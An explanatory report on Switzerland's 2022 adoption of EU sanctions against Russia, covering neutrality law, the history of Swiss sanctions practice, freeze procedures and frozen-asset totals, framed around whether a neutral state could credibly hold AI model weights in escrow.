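# Switzerland's 2022 sanctions on Russia and whether a neutral state can hold AI weights in trust

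## Neutrality, asset freezes and escrow before 2022

Switzerland is permanently neutral, meaning it has committed in advance to stay out of any war between other states. Europe's great powers recognised this status in 1815. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full invasion of Ukraine, the Swiss government adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia and froze Russian assets in Swiss banks. The decision started a long dispute about what neutrality allows, and in September 2026 Swiss voters rejected a proposal to write a stricter form of neutrality into the constitution.

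The case also bears on a proposal in AI governance for a neutral state to keep copies of AI models in trust for countries that fear losing access to them. On the record up to 2022, neutrality committed Switzerland to very little toward foreigners who left valuables there, which would matter to a country weighing such an offer.

### The law of neutrality and neutrality policy

The binding part of neutrality is short. It goes back to two conventions signed at The Hague on 18 October 1907, one for war on land and one for war at sea. The FDFA (2026), in *Neutrality*, lists the main duties (the FDFA is the Swiss foreign ministry). A neutral state must

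- take no part in wars between other states;
- give the warring parties no military support, such as arms from state stocks or mercenaries;
- keep its territory closed to their military use;
- treat them equally in the private export of military equipment.

The duty of equal treatment is narrow. Under Article 7 of the land-war treaty, the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), a neutral need not stop private firms from selling arms to either side. Under Article 9, if it does restrict such sales, it must apply the restriction to both sides. The Swiss Federal Council (1993), the seven-member national government, reviewed these articles in a white paper on neutrality and concluded that equal treatment covers only goods made exclusively or essentially for military purposes. In other economic matters, including bank accounts, a neutral may deal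 with one belligerent and refuse the other.

In return, the neutral state has a right to the inviolability of its territory. This right protects the state against foreign armies, but it gives nothing to foreigners with money in the state's banks. Railway material is the only property with its own chapter in the land-war convention. The law of neutrality applies to wars between states, but not to civil wars or military operations authorised by the UN Security Council. Nobody has updated the conventions since 1907.

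Neutrality policy is everything a neutral state chooses to do beyond these duties to make its neutrality believable, including refusing to join other countries' economic sanctions. The Federal Council acknowledged in its white paper that when Switzerland does more than the law requires, it does so for political reasons, and that it may redefine its neutrality or even give it up without breaking any international commitment. The assembly revising the Swiss constitution had taken a similar view in 1847, when it refused to list neutrality among the country's purposes, reasoning that Switzerland might one day have to abandon it to stay independent. The white paper also called for a policy that other states could predict. This aim is in tension with the freedom to change the policy, which particularly affects foreign owners of Swiss assets.

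### Freezes, confiscation and escrow

A freeze bans the use or movement of an asset without changing who owns it. The Swiss Federal Council's *Verordnung über Massnahmen gegen gewisse Personen aus der Ukraine* (2014), an ordinance against certain Ukrainians, blocked all funds and economic resources owned or controlled by the people and companies on an attached list. Officials could release individual payments as exceptions. Confiscation permanently takes the asset from its owner. Since 2022, officials have used "immobilisation" to mean the ban on transactions with the Russian central bank's reserves, which they count separately from frozen private assets.

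The Swiss government can freeze assets by two legal routes, according to *International sanctions and independent freezing measures* by FINMA, the financial regulator. It can use the Embargo Act to join sanctions adopted by others, which the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) then administers. It can also order its own freeze to safeguard Swiss interests, as it did with the Ukrainians' assets in 2014, and the foreign ministry then takes charge.

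Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Escrow is an old commercial arrangement in which a third party holds something and must hand it over when agreed conditions are met.

Suppose a French company supplies an AI model to the Turkish government over the internet, and Turkey worries about a future dispute with the EU. The company deposits an encrypted copy of the weights with a custodian in Geneva. The contract requires the custodian to give Turkey the copy and the key if a French or EU order cuts off the service for more than thirty days. Turkey is the beneficiary, and Switzerland, whose law governs the custodian, is the host state.

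Under this arrangement, the condition for release is met when Turkey and the EU have fallen out, which is also when the EU is most likely to impose sanctions and ask Switzerland to join them. If a Swiss freeze then covered the weights, Turkey would keep its claim but receive nothing. Freezing money is very different from confiscating it, because the owner may get it back years later. The difference is smaller for weights, because a model released after several years may be obsolete. It therefore matters a good deal how often, and against whom, Switzerland has joined sanctions imposed by others.

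### Swiss sanctions practice from 1920 to 2003

Switzerland has taken part in economic sanctions, with a long interruption, for about a century. When it joined the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, in 1920, it accepted a duty to take part in the League's economic sanctions but not its military ones, a policy historians call differential neutrality. Joining was contentious enough at home to need a popular vote, and according to Expatica's *From the League to the UN*, no other country held one.

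The arrangement lasted until 1938. By then the League had lost most of its authority, and Switzerland, with the League Council's approval, returned to treating all sides equally and taking no part in economic sanctions. *Neutrality initiative*, a briefing for the 2026 vote by the political party Volt Switzerland, describes this policy as integral neutrality. The Swiss kept to it, with lapses, through the Second World War and most of the Cold War. They froze German assets in 1945 under Allied pressure. In 1951, during the Korean War, they restricted exports of strategic goods to the Eastern Bloc alone, as E-International Relations' *Beyond All Historical Barriers* notes. When the Security Council ordered an economic embargo on Rhodesia in 1966, Switzerland did not join, but it held its trade with Rhodesia at the average of earlier years so that Swiss firms would not profit from the embargo.

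Switzerland ended its abstention after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. It was not yet a UN member and had no obligation to act, but it joined the UN's economic sanctions on Iraq in full. According to *Neutralitätspraxis der Schweiz* (Interdepartementale Arbeitsgruppe, 2000), a later review by senior officials, the Federal Council reasoned that the law of neutrality imposes almost no economic duties and that standing aside would in effect favour the lawbreaker. It also judged that sanctions carried little risk of drawing Switzerland into the fighting. The government still refused military help, and in January 1991 it did not let combat aircraft cross Swiss airspace.

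The 1993 white paper turned this improvisation into doctrine and extended it. The Federal Council said it was willing in principle to join economic sanctions imposed outside the UN as well, deciding case by case, when a group of regionally important states acted against a state that had broken international law or disturbed the peace. It argued that other countries would not respect neutrality if its effect was to keep business going with a lawbreaker. Many Swiss dispute that argument, but the government had stated in print, 29 years before the 2022 sanctions, that it might join sanctions of this kind.

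Switzerland first acted on the announcement in 1998. Yugoslav forces were repressing the Albanian majority in Kosovo, the Security Council had agreed only on an arms embargo, and the EU adopted its own sanctions. Between April and June, Switzerland joined six of the EU's seven measures, including a ban on new investment and an asset freeze.

The closest precedent for 2022 came in March 1999, when the NATO countries began bombing Yugoslavia without a Security Council mandate. This was now a war between states, and the Federal Council declared that the law of neutrality applied. It closed Swiss airspace to NATO's military flights. It also kept its existing sanctions on Yugoslavia, including the asset freeze, and joined most of the new ones that the EU added during the bombing. The Interdepartementale Arbeitsgruppe found that only one measure, the EU's oil embargo, conflicted with the Hague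 rules. The government regarded oil as a war good, like munitions, so a ban on exports to Yugoslavia would have required the same ban for the NATO countries. Instead, it required traders to report certain oil deals. The government thus treated fuel, but not frozen bank accounts, as military support. The distinction is a little awkward, and the officials themselves conceded that Swiss policy looked incoherent from outside.

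Parliament passed a dedicated sanctions statute in 2002, the year Switzerland joined the UN and so became bound by the Security Council's sanctions. Under Article 1 of the Embargo Act, in full the *Federal Act of 22 March 2002 on the Implementation of International Sanctions* (2002), the government may implement sanctions ordered by the UN, by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) or by Switzerland's "most significant trading partners", if they serve to secure respect for international law. In practice the trading partner is the EU. Since the Act came into force on 1 January 2003, the Federal Council has been able to choose whether to adopt all, part or none of an EU sanctions regime, which it does by ordinance.

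*Beteiligung des Bundes an Wirtschaftssanktionen* (2017), by the Swiss parliament's evaluation body, the Parlamentarische Verwaltungskontrolle, reviewed Switzerland's response to fourteen EU sanctions regimes since 1998. Switzerland had adopted eight in full, including those on Belarus, Libya, Syria and Zimbabwe, and three in part, on Yugoslavia, Iran and Burundi. It had declined to adopt the other three, which were the sanctions on Moldova in 2003, those on North Korea in 2013 and the measures over Ukraine in 2014.

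The evaluators also found that Switzerland had adopted the EU's sanctions in full whenever its relations with the target were comparatively unimportant. Officials examined a case closely mainly when significant Swiss interests were at stake. This discretion protects a target country only as long as Switzerland values its relations with that country more than the EU's goodwill.

### Crimea in 2014

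After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the EU and the United States imposed sanctions on it. On 26 March the Federal Council condemned the annexation and, according to SECO's *Federal Council addresses the situation in Ukraine* (2014), resolved to stop anyone from using Switzerland to evade the sanctions. A week later it decided against adopting the EU's sanctions and issued an ordinance against evasion instead. According to the law firm Bär & Karrer's briefing *Switzerland*, it did so because Switzerland chaired the OSCE that year and hoped to help find a political settlement with all the parties.

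VQF's *New Ordinance of 2 April 2014 on measures to prevent the circumvention* summarised the ordinance's two main parts for financial firms. Firms could not open new business relationships with the people concerned, and they had to report existing ones. If a Russian official on the EU's list had accounts in Paris and Zurich, the Swiss bank had to report the Zurich account but did not have to freeze it, as the French bank did with the Paris account. The official could keep using the Zurich account but could not open a new one there to receive money moved out of the EU to avoid sanctions.

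Over the following months the gap between Swiss and EU sanctions narrowed. The Federal Council updated its lists in May and early August to follow the EU's. On 27 August it widened the ordinance to cover the sanctions the EU had imposed in July, after Russia's role in the fighting in eastern Ukraine had grown, and in November it added the EU's September sanctions. It also restricted some trade with Crimea. Swiss authorities issued no licences to export war material to Russia or Ukraine, as SECO reported in *Ukraine*, so there was no conflict with the duty of equal treatment. But Switzerland never adopted the EU's asset freeze on listed Russians.

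The evidence on whether the halfway policy worked is incomplete. Economists at the University of St. Gallen, working for the Parlamentarische Verwaltungskontrolle, checked customs data and found no sign that traders had used Switzerland to get round the EU sanctions it had not adopted. But the data were poor and covered only goods. The evaluators had no comparable figures for money, which is the part that matters for custody. Interviewees told them that internationally active Swiss banks tend to follow the strictest sanctions in force anywhere, often the American ones, whatever Swiss law requires. A Russian client in 2015 may therefore have been able to do less in practice than the ordinance allowed.

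On 28 February 2022 the Federal Council amended this ordinance and removed the reference to evasion from its title. Peter (2022), in *Questions over Swiss neutrality*, called the new course a clear departure from the previous one, which was true of Swiss policy towards Russia. The sanctions were also far larger in scale than anything Switzerland had done against Belarus or Zimbabwe. But Switzerland had been adopting EU sanctions for 24 years, and in 1999 it had kept a freeze in place against one side of a war between states. Russians who thought the refusal of 2014 had given them a right were mistaken, because it decided only one case and the statute left the Federal Council free to decide the next one differently. The Interdepartementale Arbeitsgruppe had warned in 2000 that much of the Swiss public, too, knew little or nothing of the change of course in 1993, which may be one reason why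 the 2022 decision looked newer than it was.

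## What Switzerland decided in 2022 and how much it has frozen

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Federal Council at first added more names to its 2014 ordinance. Four days later it adopted the EU's sanctions and froze the assets of everyone on the EU's list. By 2026 Switzerland had frozen 8.5 billion francs in private assets and immobilised 6.8 billion in Russian central bank reserves. The EU chose nearly all the private owners affected, because Swiss law lets the government copy sanctions but gives it little power to design its own.

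### From 24 to 28 February 2022

On 23 February the EU adopted a package of sanctions after Russia recognised two regions of eastern Ukraine as independent states. The Federal Council condemned Russia's conduct the same day and said it would study the package, with the aim of preventing evasion through Switzerland. Russia invaded the next day. Ignazio Cassis, the foreign minister, who also held the rotating presidency that year, then announced that Switzerland would in principle copy the EU's list of names into the 2014 ordinance. When journalists asked whether Switzerland was adopting the sanctions themselves, Cassis could not confirm it. According to two Swiss news outlets cited by Ammann (2024) in *Die Schweiz übernimmt die EU-Sanktionen gegen Russland*, a chronicle from the University of Bern, the economics minister, Guy Parmelin, had mistakenly put no formal proposal before the government,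 so it had no sanctions to approve.

On Friday 25 February the economics department (EAER), which includes SECO, carried out what Cassis had announced. EAER's *Ordinance on measures to prevent the circumvention of international sanctions* (2022) records that it added 363 individuals and 4 entities to the list from 6 p.m. Those listed now came under the 2014 rules, which did not block existing accounts, so Swiss law still allowed them to withdraw all their money from Swiss banks over the weekend.

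The government came under pressure over the weekend. The presidents of two parties in the governing coalition, Gerhard Pfister of the Centre and Thierry Burkart of the liberal FDP, called on it to do more, and Burkart wanted it to adopt the EU's sanctions in full. Protesters at Bern's largest peace demonstration since the Iraq war of 2003 criticised the Federal Council. The EU's ambassador urged Switzerland to show courage and determination, and Wendy Sherman, the American deputy secretary of state, sought to speak directly with the top official at the Swiss foreign ministry. Only the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP) opposed sanctions on grounds of neutrality, and its former minister Christoph Blocher said that by adopting them Switzerland had become a party to the war. By Sunday Cassis was calling adoption "very probable" (Reuters, *Neutral Swiss adopt EU sanctions against Russia in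 break with past*, 2022).

On Monday 28 February the Federal Council held an extraordinary meeting and adopted the EU packages of 23 and 25 February. The announcement, SECO's *Switzerland adopts EU sanctions against Russia* (2022), set out several measures:

- an immediate freeze on the assets of the people and companies on the list;
- financial sanctions on President Vladimir Putin, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin and Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov, also with immediate effect;
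- a ban on Russian aircraft in Swiss airspace from three that afternoon, except for humanitarian, medical or diplomatic flights;
- entry bans on a number of people with ties to Switzerland who were close to Putin, and a partial suspension of the visa agreement with Russia.

The government said Russia's attack on a sovereign European country was the deciding factor in its change of position. It also said it would examine each later EU package case by case, as before, so it had formally committed itself only to the two packages it had already adopted.

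MME's *Switzerland adopts EU sanctions against Russia* describes the move from preventing evasion of EU sanctions to adopting them as significant symbolically, legally and practically. The main practical change was the asset freeze. A listed Russian official who could still pay bills from an old Zurich account on Sunday lost access to it on Monday.

The detailed law followed on 4 March, when the Federal Council rewrote the whole ordinance. According to GPK-S's *Nachkontrolle* (2023), a report by the oversight committee of parliament's upper house, officials took under five days to turn more than a hundred pages of EU sanctions into Swiss law, clear the text with every department and translate it. The new text also banned transactions with the Russian central bank and adopted the EU's measures on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. Parmelin told the committee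 that deciding in principle at once and issuing the full ordinance later had largely prevented evasion. As the responsible minister, he was judging his own department, and his assessment does not cover the days before 28 February, when existing accounts were still open.

Little of this looks planned. In April the newspaper Le Temps quoted a confidential letter in which parliament's intelligence oversight delegation rebuked the government for poor preparation and said security officials had briefed ministers too little and too late. One Swiss paper called the decision a "Bernese pirouette". Cassis replied that the government had seldom decided anything so important so fast, and that it first had to work out how far it could follow the EU without breaching neutrality. SECO later told the GPK-S that the Federal Council had thought it important to avoid differences with the EU and the United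 States when choosing which sanctions to adopt. The 1993 doctrine had made adoption possible but did not specify how the government should respond when a war began.

### How a freeze works

A routine listing shows the procedure better than the rush of 2022 does. On 31 March 2026 the economics department changed Annex 8 of the ordinance, which holds the names of everyone under an asset freeze. The notice that VQF (2026), a self-regulatory body for financial firms, sent to its members gives the sequence. In general it runs as follows:

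1. The EU puts a person or company on its sanctions list.
2. The Swiss economics department copies the entry into Annex 8 and updates SECO's public database.
3. At a fixed hour, in this case 11 p.m. on 1 April, the change takes effect. Banks must then block everything they hold that the person owns or controls, directly or through others.
4. The banks report the assets and the business relationship to SECO.

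No court takes part in any of these steps. The ordinance binds a bank as soon as the name is on the list, so the bank does not wait for an order about a particular account.

The procedure is quick once the Swiss government starts it, but the government sometimes delays. The EU adopted its 19th package on 23 October 2025, and Switzerland added 64 names in response seven weeks later, on 12 December. The EU adopted its 20th package on 23 April 2026, and the first Swiss listings followed four weeks later, on 22 May. During such a gap, Swiss law does not require banks to freeze the accounts of those newly listed by the EU, although many Swiss banks follow foreign sanctions anyway.

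The Swiss Federal Council's *Ordinance on measures related to the situation in Ukraine* (2022) defines the assets subject to the freeze to include cash, deposits, debts, securities and derivatives, along with interest, dividends and other income from them. SECO has also blocked houses, sports cars, works of art, furniture and musical instruments. The owner bears the costs, which may include fees on an account they cannot use, since SECO lists bank charges among the things that can change the value of frozen assets.

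The hard part is finding out who owns what, because a listed person may hold assets through a chain of companies or in a relative's name, and the bank has to decide whether that person really controls them. Banks may block assets provisionally while they investigate, and must release them if they cannot establish ownership or control. Erwin Bollinger, then the SECO official in charge of sanctions, described the result in Swissinfo's *Switzerland has frozen CHF7.5bn in assets under Russia sanctions*: "The tendency is to block more than would be necessary." That is to be expected, since banks face prosecution if they block too little. The early figures, discussed below, support his account.

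SECO told the GPK-S that it copies the names on the EU's sanctions list unchanged. It said the large EU states have the information to draw up such lists, while the Swiss intelligence service does not supply enough to check the entries. A listed person can ask the Swiss authorities for removal, but the request does not count as a legal remedy, and the authorities often put quick adoption of the EU's list ahead of other considerations. A foreign owner who thinks the EU has made a mistake will therefore get little help from Swiss officials, who have no independent file on the case.

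Before the war, SECO had the equivalent of 0.7 of a full-time post for the measures on Russia and Ukraine. It moved staff over from other work and got five extra posts in May 2022, and by the end of the year its sanctions unit had 25 people. Officials complained that banks kept hiring away experienced staff. SECO can enter business premises without notice and inspect documents, but it made its first on-site checks at banks, with the financial regulator FINMA, only in the autumn of 2022. The cantons run the land registries and tax offices, but several did not at first know what their role in reporting was. In its first months, the freeze therefore depended mostly on what banks chose to look for and report.

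### What the Embargo Act does not allow

The Embargo Act does not let the Federal Council devise its own sanctions, or add a name to the list under the Act if the EU has left it off. When Ukraine's ambassador pressed the Federal Council in March 2022 to do more about the wealth of Russian oligarchs, the government could enforce the existing list more strictly but could not use the Act to extend it. The Act's wording also covers sanctions imposed by major trading partners other than the EU, but as of the GPK-S report in November 2023, Switzerland had never adopted sanctions from any of them, including the United States.

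The Federal Council can get around the Act by issuing an emergency ordinance under Article 184 of the constitution, as it did for the Ukrainians' assets in 2014. It used its constitutional powers again in 2022, for the entry bans of 28 February and for export rules on military goods that it had to apply to Ukraine as well as Russia. But it told the committee that sanctions work best with broad international support, and that Swiss measures alone would have hardly any effect. It has based its freeze of Russian assets on the EU's list.

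The result is lopsided. Switzerland can easily do less than the EU, and can do more only by emergency ordinance. It has done less on several occasions:

- In March 2022 it declined to copy the EU's ban on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, while agreeing that they spread propaganda.
- It put off a ban on public contracts with Russian nationals and organisations from April to August 2022, until officials had settled what the ban meant for the cantons.
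- In May 2026 it left seven companies in a third country off its list when it copied the other new names. SECO said that operational measures would prevent evasion, and did not name the companies or the country.

Switzerland's asset freezes have otherwise closely matched the EU's. On 25 February 2026, SECO reported that about 2,600 individuals and entities were subject to asset freezes in Switzerland and that the list was identical to the EU's. The same announcement introduced a ban on certain AI services. The lists stopped matching exactly three months later, when Switzerland left out the seven companies, but the Swiss list kept growing and had about 2,790 entries in August, according to SECO.

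In 2022 the Federal Council said it would decide case by case whether to adopt EU sanctions, and formally it still does. By April 2025 it had adopted 15 of the EU's 16 packages, and the 16th was only a few weeks old. It has since adopted most of the measures in the 19th and 20th. A Russian investor could have predicted fairly well whether Switzerland would freeze an account by watching the EU. The only known exceptions among the listings are the seven companies, which were not in Russia.

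### How much Switzerland has frozen

The table gives SECO's separate counts of private assets and central bank reserves, in billions of Swiss francs.

| Date | Private assets (frozen) | Central bank reserves (immobilised) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 5.75 | not yet counted |
| 7 April 2022 | 7.5 | not yet counted |
| 12 May 2022 | 6.3 | not yet counted |
| July 2022 | 6.7 | not yet counted |
| 25 November 2022 | 7.5 | not yet counted |
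| May 2023 | – | 7.4 |
| 31 December 2023 | 5.8 | – |
| April 2024 | – | 7.24 |
| August 2024 | 7.1 | – |
| March 2025 | 7.4 | 7.45 |
| 1 July 2026 | 8.5 | – |
| November 2026 | – | 6.8 |

The assets in both columns still belong to their owners, because the government has refused to confiscate them. Press reports are sometimes imprecise about this. For example, Bloomberg's *Swiss Frozen Russian Asset Tally Jumps to $8.4 Billion* (2025) also calls the frozen private assets "confiscated".

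The first large change in the frozen total came in the spring of 2022, mostly because banks corrected their earlier freezes. Between 7 April and 12 May, they froze another 2.2 billion francs but released 3.4 billion that they had frozen as a precaution, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland releases CHF3 billion of frozen Russian assets* (2022). Including the 7.5 billion already frozen, they released about 35 per cent of 9.7 billion francs. Bollinger explained that Switzerland could not freeze money without sufficient grounds. The owners had temporarily lost access to a large sum even though nobody could show that a sanctioned person owned or controlled it. An escrow beneficiary would have to expect the same caution from a custodian.

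By late November 2022, the total had climbed back to 7.5 billion and the list had grown to 1,239 individuals and 116 businesses.

During 2023 it fell to 5.8 billion, and this time releases had little to do with it. SECO gave a breakdown:

- it froze a further 580 million francs, after its own investigations and checks by banks;
- it released 140 million that had turned out not to meet the legal conditions for a freeze;
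- removals from the EU's list took off 150 million, and additions to it brought in 50 million;
- some assets rose in value, by 280 million in all.

These changes alone would have raised the total by about 620 million, but it fell by 1.7 billion, so the remaining assets must have lost roughly 2.3 billion in value. SECO attributed the loss to securities, particularly those tied to Russia, which had dropped because of international sanctions. The owners could not sell these securities while the price fell.

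The numbers are rough between counts because banks send SECO updated values once a year. Early in 2024, Swissinfo reported 7.7 billion for the end of 2023, nearly two billion more than the figure SECO published in April.

By March 2025 the total had risen again, to 7.4 billion francs. According to the breakdown SECO gave at the time, as reported by the Russian news agency TASS (2025), completed investigations added 1.7 billion francs, gains in value added 320 million and new listings added 130 million. Delistings, approved exceptional releases and losses in value together removed 510 million. Bloomberg linked the rise to Switzerland's adoption of further EU sanctions against hundreds of people and companies, but new listings account for only a small part of the increase in SECO's figures.

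The number of names on the Swiss list roughly doubled between November 2022 and August 2026, while the amount frozen rose by about a billion francs. Most of the money seems to belong to people the EU listed early, and the total has changed since then because investigators traced assets and market prices moved.

The latest figure for frozen private assets, 8.5 billion francs on 1 July 2026, comes from SECO's reply to a Russian state outlet, reported in Sputnik's *瑞士经济事务部解释被冻结俄资产数量增加的原因* (2026). SECO attributed the rise to newly discovered assets and a higher gold price. Its head of sanctions, Daniel Ebi, repeated the figure at a legal conference in Geneva in November. Bloomberg and news sites on both sides of the war covered the speech, including Ukraine's BlackSeaNews in *Обсяг заморожених у Швейцарії російських активів зріс*, so the figure does not rest on Russian state media alone. The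 Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Объем замороженных в Швейцарии российских активов превысил $10 млрд* (2026) says SECO cited longer sanctions lists as well as gold. Neither account gives an amount for either cause, so it is unclear how much of the extra 1.1 billion came from gold.

### The central bank's reserves

The Swiss government had no official figure for how much in Russian central bank reserves it had immobilised until more than a year after it banned dealings in them. The ordinance of 4 March 2022 forbade transactions with the bank, and SECO counts the reserves as immobilised from 25 March, when a ban on all transactions connected with managing them took effect. The Federal Council did not order holders to report what they had until 29 March 2023. While the reports were being compiled, one Swiss newspaper put the sum at 10 billion francs. SECO announced that May that the actual figure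 was 7.4 billion (*CHF 7.4 billion of Russian central bank assets held in Switzerland*, 2023). Holders must now report every quarter.

The sum has since moved mainly with exchange rates. It stood at 7.24 billion in April 2024 and 7.45 billion a year later, then fell by 9 per cent to 6.8 billion in November 2026. Ebi said Switzerland had released nothing and the currencies in which the bank holds the reserves had lost value, according to *Объем замороженных в Швейцарии активов РФ вырос до $10,2 млрд*, a report for the Russian state broadcaster (Кашеварова, 2026).

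Sputnik reports that the EU and the G7 countries have blocked about 300 billion euros of Russian reserves, of which more than 200 billion are in the EU, mostly at the clearing house Euroclear in Belgium. The Russian reserves held in Switzerland equal 2 to 3 per cent of the 300 billion.

### The frozen share of Russian wealth

The frozen private assets look small beside the Russian money in Swiss banks, which the Swiss Bankers Association estimated in 2022 at 150 to 200 billion francs. The 7.5 billion frozen that April was 4 to 5 per cent of that, and the 8.5 billion frozen in 2026 would be 4 to 6 per cent if the estimate still held. The estimate may well be out of date, as Bloomberg noted in 2025 that nobody knew how the figure had changed.

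Critics took the gap as proof that Switzerland lacked zeal. In May 2022 the Helsinki Commission, a US government body that monitors security and human rights in Europe, called Switzerland "a leading enabler" of Putin and his circle. The Swiss government rejected this in the strongest terms, and Cassis asked the American secretary of state to correct it. Bollinger answered that not every Russian is under sanctions. Just under 900 people were on the list at the time, so the blocked assets could only be a fraction of the total.

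A second count from 2022 partly supports Bollinger. The sanctions required banks to report large deposits by Russians who were not on the list, and by 3 June they had reported 46.1 billion francs in 7,548 business relationships. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss note another slight rise in frozen Russian funds*, the duty did not apply to deposits below 100,000 francs, or to Russians who were also citizens or legal residents of Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU plus three neighbours). These exclusions may explain much of the gap between 46 billion and the bankers' estimate. Frozen assets made up about one-seventh of the combined total of reported deposits and frozen assets.

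The owners of the 46.1 billion could use their money, but a separate ban kept them from depositing more. Russian nationality alone was enough for the ban to apply, whereas a freeze applied only to those on the sanctions list.

Switzerland's record looks better beside other countries' totals. In April 2022 Bollinger said that Switzerland had frozen more than any other country, although only one other country, the Netherlands, had given a figure, of 500 million francs. By late 2022 EU members had frozen a total of 19 billion euros from Russian oligarchs, and Britain had frozen 18.4 billion pounds. Switzerland's 7.5 billion francs equalled about 40 per cent of the EU's total. But Switzerland also had far more Russian money to begin with than most EU members, so neither comparison shows whether it searched hard enough for assets to freeze. SECO says that the value of frozen assets does not directly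 indicate how well a country is enforcing its sanctions.

### Enforcement

Prosecutions are a more direct measure. SECO investigates suspected sanctions breaches, acting on tips from financial firms, customs officers and other countries. It can open administrative criminal proceedings that end in a fine. It set up a specialist team for this work after critics said in 2023 that Switzerland was doing too little to stop Russians from hiding money in its banks.

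By early 2024 SECO had received 230 reports of possible breaches and opened 47 proceedings. In April 2025 it counted more than 600 reports, 68 proceedings and 24 final convictions. The law firm Duane Morris noted that convictions had risen from 15 the previous September. About one report in nine had led to a case, and one in twenty-five to a conviction. Many reports concern suspicions that prove unfounded, so a low rate does not prove that enforcement is lax. SECO did not say how large the fines were, so it is hard to tell whether they would deter a bank or trader.

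More serious cases go to the Office of the Attorney General, which had taken over two from SECO. Its annual report, as summarised by Duane Morris, describes searches of eight residential properties in the cantons of Lucerne, Zug and Nidwalden, in an investigation into a sanctioned person's frozen assets and suspected breaches of the Embargo Act. The authorities provisionally froze 1.3 billion francs in that case. The national total rose by the same amount between the end of 2023 and August 2024, when the authorities made the criminal proceedings public. If the investigation accounts for that rise, it added more to the Swiss freeze than all the names Switzerland copied from the EU in 2023 and 2024.

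## The government's case that sanctions are compatible with neutrality

The Federal Council maintains that Switzerland can freeze Russian assets and remain neutral. Its legal argument is strong, and it has kept to the military duties of a neutral state even when they disadvantaged Ukraine. But the argument concerns what Switzerland owes to states at war. It gives much less protection to foreign owners, who keep title to a frozen asset but cannot use it until the freeze ends.

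### The argument

When asked whether the government had abandoned neutrality on 28 February 2022, the foreign ministry (FDFA) answered, "No, absolutely not." It gave its reasons in *Questions and answers on Switzerland's neutrality* (2022).

The government's case starts from the narrow scope of the law of neutrality, which neither requires nor forbids sanctions outside the trade in war goods, according to *Neutralität und Sanktionen* (2026), a fact sheet from the FDFA (EDA in German). Within days of the decision, Petrig (2022), in *Flexible Neutralität*, agreed that the sanctions did not affect Switzerland's legal status as a neutral, and Ammann (2022) also found no breach of the Hague rules. There was also a precedent from 1935, when Switzerland adopted the League of Nations' economic sanctions against Italy, the first time it had done so, according to an EDA history of Swiss neutrality.

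The government then argues that neutrality is a tool. The Federal Council (Bundesrat) wrote in its 2022 report to parliament, *Klarheit und Orientierung in der Neutralitätspolitik*, that neutrality had never been an end in itself and had always served the country's security, independence and prosperity, as well as its values. The report compares neutrality to an atom. Neutrality law is the fixed nucleus, and neutrality policy moves around it like the electrons, flexibly but within limits. On this view, staying out of sanctions is right only when it serves Swiss interests and values.

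The gravity of Russia's conduct decided the matter in 2022. The FDFA called Russia's "gross violation of the fundamental norms of international law" the yardstick for judging whether sanctions would damage Switzerland's credibility as a neutral. Russia had also broken international law in 2014, but the ministry said it had been willing to look for a political solution then. Peter quotes Foreign Minister Cassis as saying that "playing into the hands of an aggressor is not neutral." The Bundesrat's report adds that the Hague conventions are older than the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, which the Bundesrat considers probably the most fundamental change in international law since 1907.

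The claim about the law is hard to fault, but the line between economic and military measures is less firm than the image of a nucleus suggests. The same report acknowledges that the rules are few, that terms such as "military support" need a great deal of interpretation, and that courts have seldom ruled on them. In the Kosovo war the government treated oil as a war good because, according to EDA, Yugoslavia had no oil of its own and could not keep fighting without imports. A similar argument could apply to money, which a government needs to pay soldiers and buy shells. The Swiss answer is that equal treatment covers only goods and services that directly serve a belligerent's fighting power. That limit is reasonable, but the Federal Council sets it.

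The government's appeal to the gravity of Russia's invasion is a political judgment, and it gives a foreign owner of AI weights little to rely on. Switzerland has adopted EU sanctions on countries that had not invaded anyone, including Zimbabwe, so it does not require a war of aggression before imposing sanctions. The FDFA says that defining neutrality in law would take away leeway the country needs.

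### How the government applied the military duties

The government kept to the Hague duties even when they were inconvenient for Ukraine, and its case would be weak if it had not. The EU banned exports to Russia of arms, of goods with both civilian and military uses, of technology for the defence sector and shipping, and of jet fuel. Switzerland adopted these bans and also restricted exports of the goods to Ukraine, because they could be used in the war.

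According to the Bundesrat's *Bundesgesetz über die Wahrung der neutralitätsrechtlichen Verpflichtungen* (2025), an explanatory report on a draft law, Swiss firms may not export arms to Ukraine and need a licence for most of the other restricted goods. Officials refuse the licence if the purpose or the user is military, so a Ukrainian hospital can buy equipment that the Ukrainian army cannot. A general ban applies to Russia. The restrictions also cover services and intellectual property rights connected with the goods.

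Because the EU has no such sanctions on Ukraine, the government relied on its temporary powers under the constitution. In November 2025 it extended these measures for four years from March 2026 and proposed a permanent legal basis. It had considered lifting the restrictions on both countries, which neutrality would have permitted. It kept those on Ukraine largely because it wanted to keep those on Russia. Without restrictions on Russia, traders might have used Switzerland to get round the EU's bans, which would have done some harm to the country's reputation.

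The same duty applies to Swiss arms that another country already owns. The FDFA held in 2022 that a neutral state cannot ban private arms exports to one side and allow them to the other, "not even via third states". The Social Democratic Party (SP Schweiz, 2025) reports that the Federal Council has refused to let other countries pass Swiss war material on to Ukraine, on grounds of neutrality.

Voters have since loosened the domestic rules on arms exports. On 29 November 2026, 54.3 per cent approved an amendment to the War Material Act, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). It makes exports to 36 partner states easier, and buyers will no longer need Swiss consent in every case before passing the material on. Keaten (2026) reports in *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* that direct deliveries to countries at war,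 such as Ukraine, remain prohibited. The government could, however, allow deliveries to one of the 36 states even if that state were in an armed conflict.

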